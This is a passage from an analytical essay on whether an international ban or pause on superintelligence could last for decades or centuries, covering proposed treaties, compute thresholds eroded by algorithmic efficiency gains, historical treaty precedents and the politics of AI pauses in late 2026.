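He describes one way reasonable people could postpone superintelligence forever. The people who decide will usually be neither very old nor very ill, so it is reasonable for them to wait a few decades for a safer launch. By then, a new group of healthy people will be in charge, and it will be reasonable for them to wait too. Competition would normally end this pattern, but a single dominant power or an international body with wide discretion would face none. The institutions best able to hold a pause are therefore also the most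 likely to hold it for too long.

Nesov has as much reason as Bostrom to fear a permanent ban on superintelligence. If people could never settle other galaxies without superintelligence, such a ban would leave humanity with almost none of the cosmic endowment.

Enforcing a ban is the other danger. Bostrom warns that the apparatus for a global ban could push the world towards totalitarian rule, and that the rulers might then lock in their own power. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse powers to track researchers and monitor data centres, but they think the present course is worse because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. This is a strong argument for a ban lasting ten or twenty years, but a weaker one for a ban lasting 500, since every new government in that time would inherit the same powers.

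### A treaty of unlimited duration

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone, so they accept these dangers. They published *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The treaty would be "of unlimited duration", and its members would meet every three years to review it.

The treaty would require governments to put any group of chips more powerful than 16 NVIDIA H100s under international monitoring. It would also restrict research into better AI methods. If a country seemed to be building superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its facilities.

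A country could leave the agreement with twelve months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. Yudkowsky and Soares included this condition because of North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building bombs despite sanctions. They also mention stronger measures, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's data centres.

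The voting rules show how hard it is to make a ban both durable and adjustable. Every member would have to accept a change to the treaty's purpose, so one small country could keep the ban in place forever. But the treaty's technical limits could be changed by a majority vote of a 15-member council. The council needs only ten members to meet, so six votes could approve a higher limit on training if the treaty's technical staff proposed one.

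Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded. Their draft instead begins with a council of two countries, the United States and China. According to Harris, the council would decide by unanimous consent, so either country could block a move to weaken or end the ban.

The wait could end even under a treaty with no time limit. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the same website, Yudkowsky and Soares say they would most like to use the time to increase human intelligence. They believe people could solve the alignment problem, but that today's researchers can't tell a real solution from one that only looks right. They compare these researchers to alchemists who sincerely thought they were close to making gold.

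Yudkowsky and Soares's preferred remedy is to make some people smarter than Einstein or John von Neumann, perhaps through genetic engineering. Such people might notice their own errors before the results revealed them. They would also have normal human emotions and motives, which nobody can assume of an AI. Yudkowsky and Soares say biotechnology researchers have told them about promising approaches, but they consider the outcome very uncertain and want humanity to explore other options too.

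They expect the enhanced researchers to need years or decades. If the enhancement had to happen before birth, the researchers would also need about 25 years to grow up and train. The whole plan might therefore take half a century. That is far longer than Bostrom's usual waits for people now alive, but only a twentieth of Nesov's 1,000 years.

Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the ban, including several years of success on alignment problems, expert agreement that the methods would work on superintelligence, and a single development project under global monitoring. Expert agreement may be the hardest to get. Researchers can't test their methods on a superintelligence before building one, so cautious experts could always find grounds to wait longer. Unless governments agree in advance what evidence would be enough, a ban that everyone meant to be temporary could easily become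 permanent.

### How better algorithms weaken a limit on computing power

Even if governments keep the treaty, its limits will weaken as AI methods improve. Scher and colleagues would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ operations, the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform. Their limit of 16 H100s helps to enforce this. At full speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so a secret group with that many chips would need two years to reach 10²⁴.

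But developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from fewer operations. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number needed falls by a factor of three each year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined many tests into a single scale of capability and estimated a faster fall, by a factor of about six each year.

A model that stays within the limit can therefore become as capable as one that would break it today. How soon this matters depends on how far the limit is below what the best current models used. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, revealed that the company had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations for most of the Claude models it released that year. Some of those models advanced the frontier.

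This leaves roughly a hundredfold margin. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the margin lasts

ln(100) / ln(g) years

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time until a run of 10²⁴ operations matches one of 10²⁶ today |
|---|---|
| Sixfold | 2.6 years |
| Threefold | 4.2 years |
| 50% | 11 years |
| 10% | 48 years |
| 1% | 463 years |
| 0.46% | 1,000 years |

Once someone matched a Claude model from 2026, the ban would no longer be keeping AI behind the 2026 frontier, though it would not have failed, because matching that model would not amount to building superintelligence. The ban could keep AI behind that frontier for 1,000 years only if efficiency improved by less than half a percent a year.

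backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called Kaplan's figure really bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. Nesov replied that Anthropic had described only most of its models, so the strongest might have used more. If they used 10²⁷ operations, the margin would be a thousandfold, but at sixfold yearly gains that would add only 1.3 years. The worry seems justified.

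Inspectors could respond by lowering the limits every year, but a ban that relied on computing limits alone would have to become more intrusive over time. To keep pace with sixfold gains, inspectors would have to reduce the limit of 16 H100s to a single chip in about a year and a half. An H100 is three to ten times as powerful as most home computers, so within three years they would be monitoring those as well. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try.

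This is their main reason for restricting research too. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so governments could check on them through interviews, intelligence work and rewards for whistleblowers.

Progress would almost certainly slow under such a ban. The estimates of threefold and sixfold gains come from years when companies spent enormous sums and hired everyone they could. A ban would remove most of the money, many of the researchers, and the large experiments that show whether a new method works at scale. Kaplan says algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, but he also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A limit on computing should therefore slow the search for better algorithms.

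Nobody knows how far the rate would fall. Even if it fell from sixfold to 10% a year, which would be a remarkable drop, a hundredfold margin would last only 48 years. Progress can also come in sudden jumps that an average rate doesn't show. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the operations needed by a factor of 7.2. Two more discoveries of that size would reduce the margin to about twofold, and a third would eliminate it. A different approach to AI that needed few chips could make the limits useless immediately.

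### How long earlier commitments lasted

No government has ever tried to suppress a technology everywhere for 1,000 years. The closest precedents are much shorter.

| Commitment | Began | What happened | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, limiting warships | 1922 | Japan gave notice, and the treaty expired in 1936 | 14 years |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 1987 | The United States withdrew in 2019 | 32 years |
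| General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade | 1947 | A broader agreement replaced it in 1994 | 47 years |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1970 | Still in force, though North Korea left | 56 years so far |
| Japan's ban on most foreign contact | 1630s | American warships forced the country open in the 1850s | About 215 years |

Modern arms control is too young for us to know whether it can last for centuries. The Non-Proliferation Treaty may well outlast everyone now alive, and it has probably kept the number of nuclear powers down. But India, Pakistan and North Korea have tested their first nuclear weapons since it took effect, an average of one every 19 years. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even one such failure would defeat a ban on superintelligence.

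Secret cheating can also go on for years. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975 and ran a huge hidden weapons programme well into the 1980s. That treaty had no inspectors, whereas the proposed AI treaties would.

Japan's isolation is the most encouraging precedent for a delay of centuries, because one government maintained it for over 200 years. But it ended when outsiders with better technology arrived, and a ban on AI would end the same way if one capable country refused to join.

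An institution can survive for centuries without keeping its original rules. The Catholic Church is almost 2,000 years old. In the Middle Ages it forbade Christians to charge interest on loans, but it now allows this and has a bank of its own. Similarly, a treaty organisation might still exist in the year 3000 but have long since begun to permit what it was set up to prevent.

Nuclear waste is the one field in which governments routinely plan for such long periods. American regulators set radiation limits that would apply for a million years at a proposed store under Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Congress chose the site in 1987, but the Obama administration moved to abandon it in 2010, before any waste had arrived. A ban on AI would also need continuous enforcement, whereas engineers try to design waste stores so that the rock keeps the waste buried without guards, even after people forget about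 it.

Nesov suggests cryonics for people who don't want to die during the wait, but this runs into the same problem. Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. He takes its unpopularity as evidence that few opponents of a pause care most about living longer. This is weak evidence because, as one commenter told him, many people doubt that cryonics works.

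The commenter also worried about the power supply during a period of upheaval. Nesov answered that the storage tanks need no refrigeration, only fresh liquid nitrogen every few days or perhaps every couple of weeks. Over 1,000 years, that means at least 26,000 deliveries with no long interruption.

### The politics of slowing AI in late 2026

Polls have repeatedly found more Americans concerned about AI than excited about it. That concern may make a pause easier to propose, but it doesn't show that people would give up better medicine or higher incomes for decades to keep one going.

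White reported in September, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, that major AI developers had backed an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urging companies to slow down. Policymakers' reactions were mixed. In the same month, Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, described a proposal in Congress to ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry. However, any later Congress could repeal the ban, and it would not bind other countries.

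AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic delays its next AI model* (2026) reports that by the end of November, Anthropic had delayed its next model and Amodei wanted the US government to have the power to halt frontier development temporarily. A few days later he proposed a pause of 60 to 90 days before any company uses a new model to help build the next one. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) adds that he wants independent audits, and that the White House adviser David Sacks called the plan regulatory capture, meaning that the rules would serve the companies they were supposed to control.

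OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that companies instead pause at agreed levels of capability, each promising not to pass the next level until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. He would set the levels partly by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. A limit on loss would avoid the main weakness of a computing limit, because a better algorithm lowers the loss even if the model uses no more chips. But Kaplan points out that pretraining loss doesn't reflect the later stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code, so a company could stay within the limit and still make its models much more capable.

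Apart from the permanent ban, these proposals are for pauses that last months or as long as it takes to pass a test. A short pause could still matter a great deal if companies repeated it. In the earlier example of an intelligence explosion, capability doubles twenty times in just under five years. If each doubling needed a new model, and each model added a 90-day pause, the same progress would take about ten years.

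No country could maintain such a long delay alone. If the United States were six months ahead of China, two 90-day pauses would use up its lead. This helps to explain Amodei's position, which Betz (2026) reported in December in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*. He supports a full freeze only if it is global and verifiable and includes China. American and Soviet negotiators worked on and off for nine years to agree on the 1991 treaty that cut their nuclear arsenals. If AI negotiations began in 2027 and took as long, they would produce an agreement in 2036.
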